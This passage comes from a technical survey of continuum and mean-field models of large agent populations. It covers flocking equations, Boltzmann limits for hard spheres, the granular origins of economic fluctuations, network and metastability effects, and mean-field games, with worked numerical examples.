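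Another closure suits agents that move at constant speed and change only direction. *Boltzmann and hydrodynamic description for self-propelled particles* splits the distribution of directions into harmonics. The first harmonic gives the mean velocity, and the second measures how strongly agents favour one axis, whichever way they move along it. The equation for each harmonic involves the others, so the chain of equations is again infinite. If the directions are almost evenly spread and averages vary only over distances much longer than the range of interaction, as the closure assumes, the second harmonic can be expressed in terms of the first. These assumptions are reasonable for a flock that is just beginning to form. For two opposite streams, however, the first harmonic is zero and the second is as large as it can be, so this closure cannot represent them either.

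### Equations written down from symmetry

In 1995, Tu and Toner, in *How birds fly together*, bypassed the derivation altogether. They assumed that birds follow their near neighbours with random errors, that no bird has a compass, and that none is born or dies in flight. They then wrote down an equation for the mean velocity that respects these assumptions. The fuller version by Toner and Tu, in *Flocks, herds, and schools*, includes every such term with the fewest derivatives:

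∂u/∂t + λ₁(u·∇)u + λ₂(∇·u)u + λ₃∇|u|² = au − b|u|²u − ∇P(ρ) + D₁∇(∇·u) + D₂∇²u + D₃(u·∇)²u + noise

The conservation of birds, ∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0, completes the system.

The terms au − b|u|²u set the speed of the flock. If a is positive, the mean velocity grows in a random direction until its size reaches √(a/b). If a is negative, the flock has no common motion. The pressure P(ρ) pushes birds from crowded places to sparse ones. The D terms spread local differences in velocity through the flock, and the noise represents the birds' errors.

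The λ terms describe how the flow carries its own velocity pattern along. In an ordinary fluid, λ₁ = 1 and the other two are zero, because the laws of motion are the same for an observer moving at constant velocity. Birds fly through air, which singles out one frame of reference, so all three coefficients can take other values. The 1995 equation used the ordinary fluid's values. Toner and Tu added the missing terms later, which shows how easily a modeller can overlook terms that symmetry permits.

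Symmetry does not determine the coefficients, the function P(ρ) or the strength of the noise. Each coefficient may also vary with the density and the speed. The rules that individual birds follow determine all of these quantities, but the equation gives no way to calculate the quantities from them. For example, we cannot use the equation to predict how large the birds' errors must become before the coefficient a turns negative and the flock breaks up.

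Even measuring the coefficients is difficult. The equation uses the mean velocity over space, while averaging over birds gives more weight to crowded places. If half the space holds one bird per unit volume flying at speed 1 and the other half holds three flying at speed 2, the mean over space is 1.5 and the mean over birds is 1.75. Toner and Tu could not think of a simple way to measure the speed in their equation, and recommend fitting it to the observed fluctuations.

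A derivation gives the missing coefficient values. In *Hydrodynamic equations for self-propelled particles*, Bertin, Droz and Grégoire (2009) start from agents that align in pairs and obtain each coefficient as a function of the agents' parameters. This lets them calculate the density above which collective motion begins, and they compare the result with simulations. However, the derivation relies on the near-even closure described above, which drops the term (u·∇)²u even though symmetry allows it, so a derived equation can also lack terms that belong in it.

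Toner and Tu accepted unknown coefficients because they expected some large-scale properties not to depend on them. One such property is the exponent z, defined so that a disturbance of width L lasts for a time proportional to Lᶻ. In ordinary diffusion z = 2, so a disturbance ten times as wide lasts 100 times as long. For flocks in two dimensions they obtained z = 6/5, so a disturbance ten times as wide lasts only about 16 times as long. They described this value of z as exact.

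Later work has contradicted that value. *Boundary and bulk perturbations in vectorial active matter* (2026) reviews large simulations whose results are incompatible with the predicted exponents. *The inconvenient truth about flocks* (2025) shows that the exponents are wrong for flocks in which births and deaths hold the density steady, and that no exact relation between the exponents is available when the number of birds is fixed. It also rejects several newer calculations because they assume symmetries that the equations lack. *Emergent Symmetry in Constant-Density Flocks* (2026) has since derived exact exponents for flocks of constant density from a symmetry that is absent from the equation but appears at large scales, and has confirmed them numerically. Flocks with a fixed number of birds and a varying density, the case Toner and Tu set out to describe, still have no agreed exponents.

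### From colliding spheres to fluids

For colliding spheres, mathematicians have proved both steps of averaging. The spheres move in straight lines and bounce off each other without losing energy.

Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, consider about N spheres of diameter ε in three dimensions. They let N grow while holding Nε² fixed, which keeps the collision rate constant. The fraction of the volume that the spheres fill shrinks as N grows. With Nε² = 1 in a box of side 1, a million spheres fill about 0.05% of the volume and a trillion fill about 0.00005%.

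Lanford's earlier proof covers only short times because two spheres become correlated when they collide, or when both have collided with a third, and these chains of collisions multiply over time. Deng and colleagues track the whole collision history of each correlated group. They draw the histories as diagrams and use an algorithm to cut the diagrams into small pieces. This lets them bound each diagram's contribution and show that the correlations vanish in the limit.

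The result holds for as long as the Boltzmann equation has a well-behaved solution. During that time, the joint density of up to |ln ε| spheres differs from a product of independent densities by at most ε^θ, for some positive constant θ. If the theorem applied at ε = 10⁻⁶, it would cover groups of up to 13 spheres. But it requires ε to be "small enough", and how small depends on the length of time and on the solution. Like the bounds for flocks, it therefore does not give the number of spheres needed in practice.

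Deng and colleagues took the second step in 2025, for spheres in a periodic box in two or three dimensions. They first let ε go to zero at a fixed collision rate, then let that rate grow. Frequent collisions bring the velocities at each place close to a Maxwellian, so local equilibrium is proved here, not assumed. The limit gives the compressible Euler equations or, for small departures from a uniform state, the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations for flow and heat. The order of the limits matters. The 2024 theorem also allows the collision rate to grow together with the number of spheres, but only about as fast as a power of ln|ln ε|, and ln|ln ε| is only 2.6 at ε = 10⁻⁶. Spektrum's *Fields-Medaille 2026* links Deng's July 2026 Fields Medal to this work.

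In the preprint *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, Gao (2025) accepts the mathematics but denies that it settles Hilbert's problem. He argues that the spheres fill a vanishing share of the volume, so the equations describe a rescaled gas and not a dense fluid. In a dense fluid, the same spheres collide repeatedly, and the independence assumption behind Boltzmann's equation no longer holds. Deng and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

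Gao is right that the theorem does not cover liquids, but the 2024 paper restricts its claim to a "rarefied, hard sphere gas". The gas stays dilute throughout the limit, so the proof never applies Boltzmann's equation to a dense fluid. Gao's other objection, that the proof is circular because it relies on the equation where it no longer holds, is therefore weaker. Dilute gases are also real fluids. Air obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, and molecules take up well under 1% of its volume.

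### Why the theorem does not cover flocks

The proof for spheres relies on the fact that collisions conserve number, momentum and energy. The local averages of these quantities can therefore change only as the quantities flow from place to place, which takes a long time over long distances. Collisions erase all other features of the velocities much sooner, so a density, a mean velocity and a temperature are enough to describe the gas.

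Cucker–Smale agents conserve momentum but lose energy until they all move at the same velocity, so they have no lasting temperature. If the influence is one-sided, as when agents respond only to those in front of them, they do not conserve momentum either. The mean velocity might then relax as fast as everything else and need no equation of its own. Toner and Tu keep it because there is no preferred direction. In their equation, a deviation from the flock's usual speed dies out at the rate 2a, but nothing restores the flock's old heading after it turns. On large scales, direction therefore changes slowly even though the birds do not conserve momentum.

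The proof also relies on the fact that, under Newton's laws, a set of possible states keeps its volume in the space of positions and velocities over time. Alignment shrinks that volume, and Ha and Tadmor's bound on the kinetic density grows exponentially with time. Even the simplest flocking model would need different estimates from those used for spheres.

A fluid equation can also fail because there are too few agents. It requires regions that are small compared with the flock yet contain many agents, because the mean velocity of n independent agents has a random error of about 1/√n times the spread of their velocities. A cubic micrometre of air contains about 25 million molecules, so the error is 0.02% of the spread. In a flock of 1,000 birds, a region with 100 birds has an error of 10%, but there are only ten such regions, or about two in each direction. For a group of six neighbours,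 the error is 41%.

Spheres in a thin gas also have very few neighbours at any moment. Boltzmann's equation works for them because nearly all collisions are between spheres with no earlier connection. Birds that fly together can keep the same neighbours for a long time, and their velocities become correlated. Neither the theorem for spheres nor the mean-field limit, in which each agent responds to a large share of the population, covers that case.

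### Equations learned from data

Researchers can try to infer the agents' unknown rule from the motion of the whole group. Albi and colleagues list discovering governing equations from data among the growing links between multi-agent modelling and machine learning. In *Learning Swarm Interaction Dynamics from Density Evolution*, Mavridis, Tirumalai and Baras (2021) infer the interaction rule for the Cucker–Smale model. They use density because it is easier to get from video than individual paths are. One study they cite tracked individual pigeons by fitting them with GPS devices, in flocks of no more than 13.

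Their method fixes the form of the fluid equations and learns only the influence function r, which falls off roughly exponentially with distance and has adjustable strength and range. With this form, they can replace the integrals over the whole swarm with additional differential equations that a computer solves faster. An optimisation routine then solves the system repeatedly, adjusting the strength and range to bring the predicted density closer to the observed one. The equations have no P term, so they assume that all agents at the same place have the same velocity.

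One can test such a method on simulated agents by checking whether it recovers the influence function used in the simulation. For real animals the true function is unknown, so one has to test the method by predicting data that were not used in the fit, and these should come from different conditions. Suppose two candidate functions have the same strength at zero distance but ranges of 10 and 5. Within a swarm 0.1 units wide they differ by about 1%, so it would be hard to distinguish them using a recording of that swarm. Between agents 20 units apart, the influence is seven times as strong under the function with the longer range.

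A good fit does not confirm the closure either. In the example of the two groups that swap places, the first agents meet at about t = 0.94. A recording that stopped before then would agree perfectly with the one-velocity equation, and the fit could recover the correct influence function, but the forecast would still have everyone end up at 0 instead of swapping places. If the recording continued through the crossing, no influence function would fit it well, and the density alone would not show whether the function or the closure was wrong. Velocity measurements would show that the closure was wrong, because they would reveal two streams in the same place.

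## Conditions under which averaging fails

A continuum model is accurate when the chance behaviour of individual agents cancels out in the average. Theorems for fully mixed populations guarantee this if every agent has the same small influence, receives its own random pushes, responds to a large share of the others, and reacts smoothly to changes in their states. Error bounds that hold for all time usually also require a single steady state. Real populations can violate any of these conditions, and one can often calculate the resulting error.

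### Unequal influence

Suppose agent i has weight wᵢ in the average, the weights add up to 1, and the agents fluctuate independently with variance σ². The weighted average then has variance

σ² Σᵢ wᵢ²

With equal weights this is σ²/N. With unequal weights, it equals the variance of an ordinary average over

N_eff = 1/Σᵢ wᵢ²

agents, which is the effective number of agents. Let one agent in a million have weight 0.1, while the others share the remaining 0.9 equally. The large agent contributes 0.01 to the sum and the rest together contribute less than 0.000001, so N_eff is about 100. Adding another million small agents makes almost no difference if the large one keeps its weight.

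A large agent can also change the outcome. In the majority-following model at β = 1.5, let an agent of weight 0.1 hold +1 permanently. The others, whose average opinion is m′, now see 0.1 + 0.9m′, and their equation becomes

dm′/dt = tanh(1.35m′ + 0.15) − m′

This equation has no fixed point on the −1 side. A population that starts near −0.86 moves to +0.87 within a few dozen units of time, however many agents it has. The continuum approach still works here, but only because the large agent appears in the equation separately from the density of the others.

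The best-known application is to national economies. In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Gabaix (2011) proposes the granular hypothesis, that shocks to individual large firms cause much of the yearly variation in a country's output. He estimates that a large firm's growth has a standard deviation of about 12% a year. With a million independent, equal-sized firms this volatile, total output would vary by only 12%/√1,000,000 = 0.012%, whereas actual economies vary by around 1%.

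Firm sizes, however, have a heavy tail. The share of firms larger than x falls as x^(−ζ), and US census data give ζ ≈ 1.06. The largest of N firms has a size of about N^(1/ζ), while total output grows in proportion to N, so the largest firm's share of output falls only as N^(−(1−1/ζ)). Gabaix proves that for ζ between 1 and 2, the volatility of total output falls at the same rate. At ζ = 1 it falls as 1/ln N, and the usual 1/√N rate holds only when ζ is 2 or more. With a hundred times as many firms, volatility would fall tenfold under the usual rule but only by a factor of 1.3 at ζ = 1.06. In Gabaix's simulations of a million firms with ζ = 1, the median volatility is 1.4%, the same as for about 70 firms of equal size. *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2026) also finds that volatility falls more slowly than 1/√N in simulated networks of firms.

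Gabaix tested the hypothesis on US data for 1952–2008, using the 100 largest listed firms outside energy and finance. He subtracted the average growth in sales per worker from each firm's own, weighted the results by sales, and added them up. The sum accounts for about a third of the variation in GDP growth. In 1970, for example, a ten-week strike helped cut General Motors' sales by 31%. Gabaix puts the direct effect at about 0.5% of GDP, in a year when growth was 3 percentage points below trend.

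The estimate depends on how much large firms fluctuate. Gabaix considered that volatility might fall with size, but judged the effect small and suspected that data on listed firms exaggerated it. Using data on all US employers, Yeh found in *Revisiting the Origins of Business Cycles With the Size-Variance Relationship* (2025) that the largest firms are the least volatile. Allowing for this reduces the share of US fluctuations explained by the hypothesis to 15%. Yeh calls this a lower bound, although an earlier summary of the work, *Can an Individual Large Firm Impact the U.S. Business Cycle?* (Yeh, 2021), gave 15% as the maximum. Either way, 15% is far more than five million firms of equal size would produce.

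Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a large firm may grow because the economy is growing. Gabaix calls his results provisional for this reason. Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues (2019), in *Debunking the granular origins of aggregate fluctuations*, accept that large firms matter but find that the effect comes from their investment, which adds to demand, rather than their productivity. This changes the economic explanation but not the statistical point that a few large firms keep fluctuations from averaging out.

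Heavy tails affect the shape of the fluctuations as well as their size. An average over many small independent agents follows a bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. Solomon and Golo (2018), in *Microeconomic Structure determines Macroeconomic Dynamics*, report that swings in stock-market indices instead have a heavy tail with the same exponent as the distribution of investors' wealth. They attribute the swings to the wealthiest investors.

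### Shared noise

Equal weights do not help if the same events affect everyone. If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

If the states of N agents each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ > 0, the variance of their average tends to ρσ² instead of zero as N grows. The effective number of independent agents never exceeds 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.01, averaging over a million agents reduces the variance no more than averaging over a hundred independent ones.

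Even a correlation that is hard to notice between two agents can cause most of the variation in the average of a large population. Among the 100 largest US firms, Gabaix found a correlation of 0.023 in the growth of sales per worker, and concluded that most of the variation is specific to each firm, which is true of a single firm's growth. But if each firm's growth has a standard deviation of 12%, average growth across an unlimited number of equal firms with this correlation would still have a standard deviation of 12% × √0.023 = 1.8%. Gabaix's simulations produced less, 1.4%, from unequal sizes alone. Correlation and unequal sizes can also be linked. Gabaix notes that when firms trade with each other, the factor that moves them all may itself be a sum of shocks to individual firms.

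With shared noise, the limit of the population is still a density, but a random one. Suppose that each agent on a line receives its own noise of strength D and that a common random push B, of strength σ₀, moves all of them together. Once the history of B is given, the agents become independent of each other as N grows, and their density obeys

df = [−∂(f V)/∂x + (D + σ₀²/2) ∂²f/∂x²] dt − σ₀ (∂f/∂x) dB

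The last term shifts the whole density left or right with each common push. More agents make the density smoother but no more predictable.

Suppose that turbulence acts separately on each drone in a swarm and spreads the swarm over 1 metre, while gusts move all the drones together by a typical 2 metres. The swarm has a spread of 1 metre in every flight, but its position differs from flight to flight. The density averaged over many flights has a spread of √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 metres, so a deterministic equation fitted to this average would predict more than twice the actual spread in every flight.

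### Networks and few contacts

In the general equation, every agent responds to all the others. On a network, each agent responds only to its contacts, and its degree is the number of contacts it has. A network is dense if the typical degree grows in proportion to N, and sparse if it grows more slowly or not at all.

A dense network can have a continuum limit that keeps its structure. Give each agent a label u between 0 and 1, and let G(u, v) be the strength of the links between agents with labels near u and agents with labels near v. The function G is called a graphon. It is the pattern one would see in a table of all the links after shrinking the table until the single entries blur together. Each label then has its own density f(t, x, u), which moves with velocity

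V(t, x, u) = ∫∫ G(u, v) K(x, y) f(t, y, v) dy dv

The simplest example is a population with two equal communities. Let the agents follow the majority with β = 1.5, but let 90% of what each one sees come from its own community. The averages m₁ and m₂ obey

dm₁/dt = tanh[1.5(0.9m₁ + 0.1m₂)] − m₁

and the same equation with m₁ and m₂ exchanged. One stable fixed point has m₁ = 0.66 and m₂ = −0.66, so that 83% of each community agree with each other and disagree with the other community. The overall average is zero, a state that the fully mixed equation wrongly describes as unstable. Adding agents does not correct this, because the error comes from leaving out the communities.

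Mathematicians have extended graphon limits in several directions. *Mean-field limits for stochastic particle systems on dense graphs* (Koutsimpela, 2026) treats particles that hop between the sites of a dense network. *Graphon mean field systems* (2020) allows the degree to grow more slowly than N if the influence of each contact is scaled up to match. Ordinary graphons are not general enough for a wider class of sparse networks, including those with one-sided influence, so *Mean-field limit of non-exchangeable systems* (Jabin, Poyato and Soler, 2021) introduces extended graphons to describe the limit.

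The accuracy of all such limits depends on how many contacts each agent has. Lacker, Yeung and Zhou (2024), in *Quantitative propagation of chaos for non-exchangeable diffusions via first-passage percolation*, study agents who each respond to the average of m contacts. They show that the joint distribution of k agents has a relative entropy of order (k/m)² with respect to independent agents, for k up to about m, regardless of the population size N. Ignoring constants, the probabilities for two agents could be off by 20% if each has ten contacts. The error vanishes if m grows with N, however slowly, but not if m stays bounded.

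A ring shows what goes wrong when m is small. Let each majority-follower see only its two neighbours, with β = 1.5. If they agree, their average is ±1 and the agent joins them with probability 0.95. If they disagree, it tosses a fair coin. The response is therefore exactly proportional to the neighbours' average, and the expected overall opinion obeys

dm/dt = −(1 − tanh 1.5) m = −0.095m

On a ring of any size, any majority halves about every seven units of time, whereas the density equation predicts that it would settle at 0.86. The equation also treats neighbours as independent, so it predicts that they agree half the time in an evenly split population. On the ring they agree 82% of the time, because each agent keeps influencing the neighbours that influence it, and long runs of the same opinion form.

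Even with many contacts, it matters where the agents start. Sridhar and Kar (2021), in *Mean-field approximations for stochastic population processes with heterogenous interactions*, simulated 1,000 agents on a ring, each choosing repeatedly between two actions. The payoff from action 1 is the share of an agent's contacts who use action 1, and the payoff from action 2 is twice the share who use action 2. At the start, 20% of the agents used action 2. The paper compares the simulations with the fully mixed equation and with a version that accounts for the network by using a separate equation for each agent's probabilities.

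When the 200 users of action 2 were clustered together, the network-aware equations matched simulations with 100 and with 500 contacts per agent, but the fully mixed equation did not. When the users were scattered at random, the fully mixed equation worked well with 200, 500 or 800 contacts. Action 2 is the better choice for an agent if more than a third of its contacts use it. With random scattering, about 20% of nearly every agent's contacts use action 2, so nearly every agent prefers action 1, as the fully mixed equation assumes. When the users are clustered and each agent has 100 contacts, about half the contacts of an agent at the cluster's edge use action 2, so that agent prefers action 2.

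Sridhar and Kar's error bounds reflect this difference. The bound for the fully mixed equation is proportional to a number λ, which measures how much of the difference between agents can remain after each averages over its contacts. On the ring with 100 contacts, λ is 0.98, because averaging hardly changes a pattern much wider than a neighbourhood. If each agent's 100 contacts are instead chosen at random from a large population, λ is about 0.2. The bound for the network-aware equations is proportional to 1/√100 = 0.1 in both cases. Both bounds also contain a factor that grows exponentially with time. But the network-aware version needs as many equations as agents, so it loses much of the simplification that motivates a continuum model. A graphon restores that simplification when the network has a simple large-scale pattern.

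### Several steady states

To find out how long a finite, fully mixed population of majority-followers at β = 1.5 takes to cross from m = 0.86 to −0.86, one can start from the long-run probability of each value of m, which is roughly proportional to e^(N g(m)), with

g(m) = βm²/2 − ((1 + m)/2) ln((1 + m)/2) − ((1 − m)/2) ln((1 − m)/2)

The logarithms come from counting the arrangements of opinions that produce the average m, and βm²/2 is the effect of conformity. The population must pass through m = 0 to change sides. At that point g is 0.693, compared with 0.808 at m = 0.86. The difference of 0.115 is the barrier per agent, and the mean time to change sides grows like e^(0.115N). The full formula also has a constant factor of about 20 in this model. The table assumes that each agent acts once a second on average.

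| N | e^(0.115N) | Mean time to change sides |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 300 | 2 hours |
| 100 | about 100,000 | nearly a month |
| 1,000 | about 10⁵⁰ | about 10⁵¹ seconds |

A group of fifty agents will change sides several times a day, but a group of a thousand would take longer than the age of the universe (about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds).

The result depends on whether the limit of many agents or the limit of long times is taken first. If N goes to infinity first, m stays at 0.86 however long one waits. If time goes to infinity first, any finite population spends half its time on each side, so the expected value of m is 0, and it remains 0 as N then grows. A modeller therefore has to compare the running time with e^(0.115N). A run of a million time units requires more than about 120 agents. When noise is strong, the order of the limits may not matter. *On the diffusive-mean field limit for weakly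 interacting diffusions exhibiting phase transitions* (2020) proves this for agents diffusing in a periodic landscape, viewed over long times and distances.

Between crossings, the continuum equation remains a good approximation. Levin and colleagues show that if the population is confined to one side, its state stops depending on where it started within about N ln N steps, or ln N units of time. The barrier is much lower near the transition. For β = 1 + δ with small δ, *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* puts the barrier at about ¾δ² per agent. At β = 1.05 this is 0.0019, so it takes about 6,000 agents to stay on one side as reliably as 100 do at β = 1.5.

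In *Metastability and Sharp Propagation-of-Chaos Thresholds*, Banerjee (2026) proves a general version for agents that move on a circle under smooth forces. The barriers are in the free energy, which plays the role of −g, and states that differ only by a rotation count as the same. If the population starts in a valley that is not the deepest, the mean-field equation is accurate for times up to e^(N(D−ε)) and fails at times beyond e^(N(D+ε)), where D is the depth of the barrier and ε is any small positive number. Donald Dawson and Jürgen Gärtner announced such "tunnelling" decades earlier but did not publish a proof. If there is a single deepest valley and the population starts there, the equation is accurate for all time because the population spends almost all its time in that valley.

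These waiting times also explain why the log-Sobolev approach to uniform bounds fails. *Phase transitions, logarithmic Sobolev inequalities, and uniform-in-time propagation of chaos* (2021) studies the log-Sobolev inequality for the whole population. If there is a steady state other than the one with the lowest free energy, the inequality weakens as N increases, meaning that noise is guaranteed to remove a smaller fraction of the relative entropy per unit of time.

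Large numbers protect a population from random reversals only when the noise is independent across agents. In the majority-following model at β = 1.5, a push of more than 0.14 against the majority, applied to every agent for long enough, reverses a population of any size. If such pushes occur once a year, a million agents will change sides about as often as a thousand.

### Short-range and singular forces

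The mean-field limit assumes that each agent feels a weak influence from many others. Agents that only repel each other at close range feel a strong influence from very few. Bruna, Chapman and Robinson (2017), in *Diffusion of particles with short-range interactions*, derive the equation for such agents when they are far apart on average. Let u be the repulsive energy of a pair, measured relative to the noise, and let ε be its range. Without outside forces, the density p of a single agent's position in d dimensions obeys

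∂p/∂t = ∇·[(1 + αNεᵈp) ∇p]

Repulsion makes crowded regions spread out faster, and α measures by how much. The mean-field assumption, that the positions of two agents are independent, gives α = ∫ u, with distance measured in units of ε. The correct value at low density is

α = ∫ (1 − e^(−u))

Agents avoid places where u is large, so they are found there less often by a factor e^(−u), which the mean-field calculation ignores. If u is constant within the range and zero beyond it, mean field overestimates α by 5% at u = 0.1, by 58% at u = 1 and fivefold at u = 5. The two formulas would agree if u carried the usual factor 1/N and so shrank as the population grew, but the repulsion between two pedestrians does not weaken in a larger city.

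For hard discs, which cannot overlap, u is infinite at short distances and the mean-field equation is undefined. The corrected formula gives α = π in two dimensions. A thousand discs of diameter 0.01 in a square of side 1 cover only 8% of the area, yet small differences in density even out 31% faster than they would without collisions. The result also depends on how the agents move. Bruna and colleagues note that if agents hop between the cells of a grid and may enter only empty ones, the interaction terms cancel, leaving the ordinary diffusion equation. Bruna and colleagues also tested a closure that keeps the density of pairs and approximates only that of triples. It was accurate for both short and long ranges, but took much more computation.

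Other forces are infinite at contact but still have a well-defined mean-field equation. In a two-dimensional fluid, for example, one vortex moves another at a speed proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between them. Han (2022), in *Entropic propagation of chaos for mean field diffusion with L^p interactions*, extends Lacker's (k/N)² rate to some forces that are infinite at contact, on a periodic domain and with a smooth enough initial distribution. The proof requires the average of the squared force to be finite, but for 1/r in two dimensions this average diverges logarithmically. Jabin and Wang's slower rate still guarantees convergence for vortices, so only a proof of the faster rate is missing.

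Averaging can also fail when agents respond too abruptly. Sridhar and Kar's theorems exclude agents who always choose the action with the higher payoff, because an arbitrarily small change in what such agents see can reverse their choice. Majority-followers approach this behaviour as β grows. At β = 10, a million agents leave an even split in less than one unit of time, compared with about 14 at β = 1.5, so the continuum equation is wrong almost from the start.

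## Populations of agents that plan ahead

The agents in the models so far react to the population's present state. A commuter who plans ahead chooses a road based on where she expects traffic to be in half an hour, and that traffic consists of other commuters making the same calculation. Mean-field games describe large populations of such agents. Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, and independently Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, introduced them about twenty years ago, as Bensoussan, Tai and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Control Theoretical Approach to Mean Field Games and Associated Master Equations*.

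The usual solution to a game with N agents is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Finding one requires working out how each agent would respond to all the others. In a mean-field game, each agent instead chooses its best strategy given a forecast of the population's density, and is too small to affect that density itself. The game is in equilibrium when the strategies that are optimal given the forecast together produce the forecast density.

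### The value equation and the density equation

Suppose each agent chooses its velocity v and also receives random pushes of strength D. Until an end time T it pays v²/2 per unit of time for effort, plus c(x, f) for being at x when the population has density f. At time T it pays a final cost h(x). Let U(t, x) be the lowest expected cost that an agent at x still has to pay from time t onwards. An equilibrium then solves two equations:

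−∂U/∂t = c(x, f) − ½|∇U|² + D ∇²U, with U(T, x) = h(x)

∂f/∂t = ∇·(f ∇U) + D ∇²f, with f(0, x) the starting density

The equation for U is solved backward in time from the final cost. An agent's best velocity is −∇U, straight down the slope of U. Moving this way lowers its remaining cost at the rate |∇U|² but takes effort at the rate ½|∇U|², so the equation includes the term −½|∇U|² for the net saving. The term c adds the cost of the present moment. The last term accounts for the random pushes. At the bottom of a valley in U, every push leads uphill, so noise raises the expected cost there.

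The equation for f runs forward in time from the starting density. It is the earlier mean-field limit with V = −∇U, so the first term moves the agents at their chosen velocities and the second spreads them out.

Neither equation can be solved on its own, because U depends on the future density and the density depends on U. The obvious method is to guess a forecast, compute the best response to it, use the resulting density as the next forecast, and repeat. This can fail even in a very simple game. Suppose commuters choose between two identical roads, and the travel time on each road is proportional to the share of commuters who take it. If the forecast is that everyone will take the first road, everyone takes the second. The next forecast is then that everyone will take the second road, so everyone switches back to the first, and the cycle repeats. The only forecast that comes true is an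 even split, which the commuters can produce by each tossing a coin.

Some games have no such forecast. Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019), in *Discrete Mean Field Games*, prove that an equilibrium exists for agents with finitely many states if costs vary continuously with the population and the rates of movement are Lipschitz. They also give an example with a jump in costs and no equilibrium. In it, an action that moves agents into a group earns a reward while the group holds at most half the population, and a penalty once it holds more. If everyone stops taking the action at one half, the group never exceeds that share, so each agent would rather continue, but if everyone continues, each would rather have stopped.

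In mean-field control, by contrast, one planner chooses for everyone and accounts for how the choices change the density. For example, the two identical roads could be replaced by a slow road that always takes one hour and a fast road whose travel time, in hours, equals the share of commuters on it. In the game, everyone takes the fast road, because it never takes longer than the slow one, and each trip lasts an hour. A planner would send half the commuters along each road, for an average trip of 45 minutes. Any commuter on the slow road could then halve her travel time by switching, so the planner's solution is not an equilibrium.

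### How much an agent can gain by deviating

The main theorem linking the continuum to real populations is that if N agents all use the strategy from a continuum equilibrium, none of them can gain more than about 1/√N by deviating. The strategy is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium.

In a population of N agents, the distribution of the other agents differs from the forecast by about 1/√N, for the same reasons as in propagation of chaos, and one agent's own move shifts it by only 1/N. An agent's expected cost under any strategy is therefore within some δ, of order 1/√N, of its value in the continuum. No strategy beats the equilibrium strategy in the continuum, so an agent who deviates in the finite population can gain at most 2δ, because the costs of the equilibrium strategy and of the deviation can each differ from their continuum values by up to δ. Doncel and colleagues use this argument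 for deviations that depend only on the agent's own state and the time. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) gives an explicit rate.

If N commuters each toss a coin to choose between the two identical roads, one who knows nothing about the others' tosses gains nothing by deviating, since both roads have the same expected cost. One who can see the others' choices takes the emptier road and saves about 0.4/√N on average. With a hundred commuters this is 0.04, or 8% of her usual cost of about 0.5, and with ten thousand it is 0.8%. In this example, the 1/√N rate therefore occurs only for an agent who can observe the chance imbalance.

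### Several equilibria

The equilibrium of a mean-field game is unique under Lasry and Lions's monotonicity condition, which roughly requires that agents do better when they keep apart, as drivers do on the roads. Bensoussan and colleagues prove that it is also unique, over any length of time, if the population's influence on each agent is weak enough. Games in which agents prefer to do what others do often have several equilibria.

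Nutz, San Martin and Tan (2018), in *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit*, study a bank run. Each client has a private signal of the bank's weakness, sees what share of the others have withdrawn, and withdraws when the signal plus a multiple of that share reaches a threshold. Suppose the share who withdraw depends on the share expected to withdraw through the majority-following response at β = 1.5, with withdrawal in place of the opinion +1. The expected and actual shares are then equal at 7%, 50% and 93%, the same three fixed points as before.

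Strategies based on any one of the three forecasts form an approximate equilibrium in a large population. Nutz and colleagues prove that equilibria like those at 7% and 93% are also limits of exact equilibria with N clients as N grows. Equilibria like the one at 50% are not such limits if the response is steep enough.

At 50%, each extra withdrawal prompts 1.5 more on average. In an exact equilibrium, no remaining client wants to withdraw and no client who withdrew would rather have stayed. Because the signals are random, a chain of withdrawals can jump past every number of withdrawals that meets these conditions. Counting the signals close to the threshold shows that, for large N, at most 45% of random draws of the signals have an exact equilibrium near 50%. Most real populations of clients could therefore only approximate the 50% solution of the continuum equations.

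Lacker (2018), in *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria*, proves for a broad class of games that as the number of agents grows, exact equilibria among agents who observe one another can converge only to continuum equilibria, if these include equilibria with extra randomness, such as mixtures. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* (2025) gives an example outside such theorems, in which equilibria with N players fail to converge because part of the population moves off to infinity.

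For games with quadratic costs and a potential, *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* (2026) shows that the limits of exact equilibria minimise the potential. A potential is a quantity that changes in step with an agent's own cost when that agent switches. In the example of the fast and slow roads, with a share w of agents on the fast one, the potential is (1 − w) + w²/2, which is lowest when everyone takes the fast road (w = 1). The average cost, (1 − w) + w², is lowest at w = ½, so minimising the potential need not minimise the average cost. *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (2018) describes another game in which the limit of large N is one of two equilibria, each with probability ½, and neither is the equilibrium with the lowest cost.

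### Long horizons

The constant in front of 1/√N grows with the length of the game. In a game of H steps, let L be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two population distributions. Yardim and colleagues bound the gain from deviating by order H³/√N if L = 1. If L > 1, their bound is roughly of order L^H/√N, and they construct a game with six states and two actions in which the gain does grow exponentially with H.

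In this game, half the agents start on the left and half on the right. Every two steps, each agent moves to one side or the other, with a probability that rises steeply with the share of agents already there. As with the majority-followers, the even split lasts only in the continuum model. In a finite population, the initial imbalance grows about fivefold every two steps, so a million agents gather on one side after roughly ten steps. After that, an agent can gain a fixed amount per round by abandoning the continuum strategy, which still chooses between the two actions at random. The total gain is proportional to H unless N is at least of order 2^H, which is about a trillion for H = 40.

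If an agent's movements do not depend on the other agents, L cannot exceed 1 and this example is impossible. Many learning studies assume such independence and let crowding affect only the rewards. The assumption suits commuters whose routes are open whatever the traffic, but not an epidemic, where the number of infected people determines how fast others become infected. Even in the six-state game, Yardim and colleagues find a simple strategy that agents gain little per step by abandoning when the game is long. This strategy is a good approximate solution, but it differs from the continuum solution.

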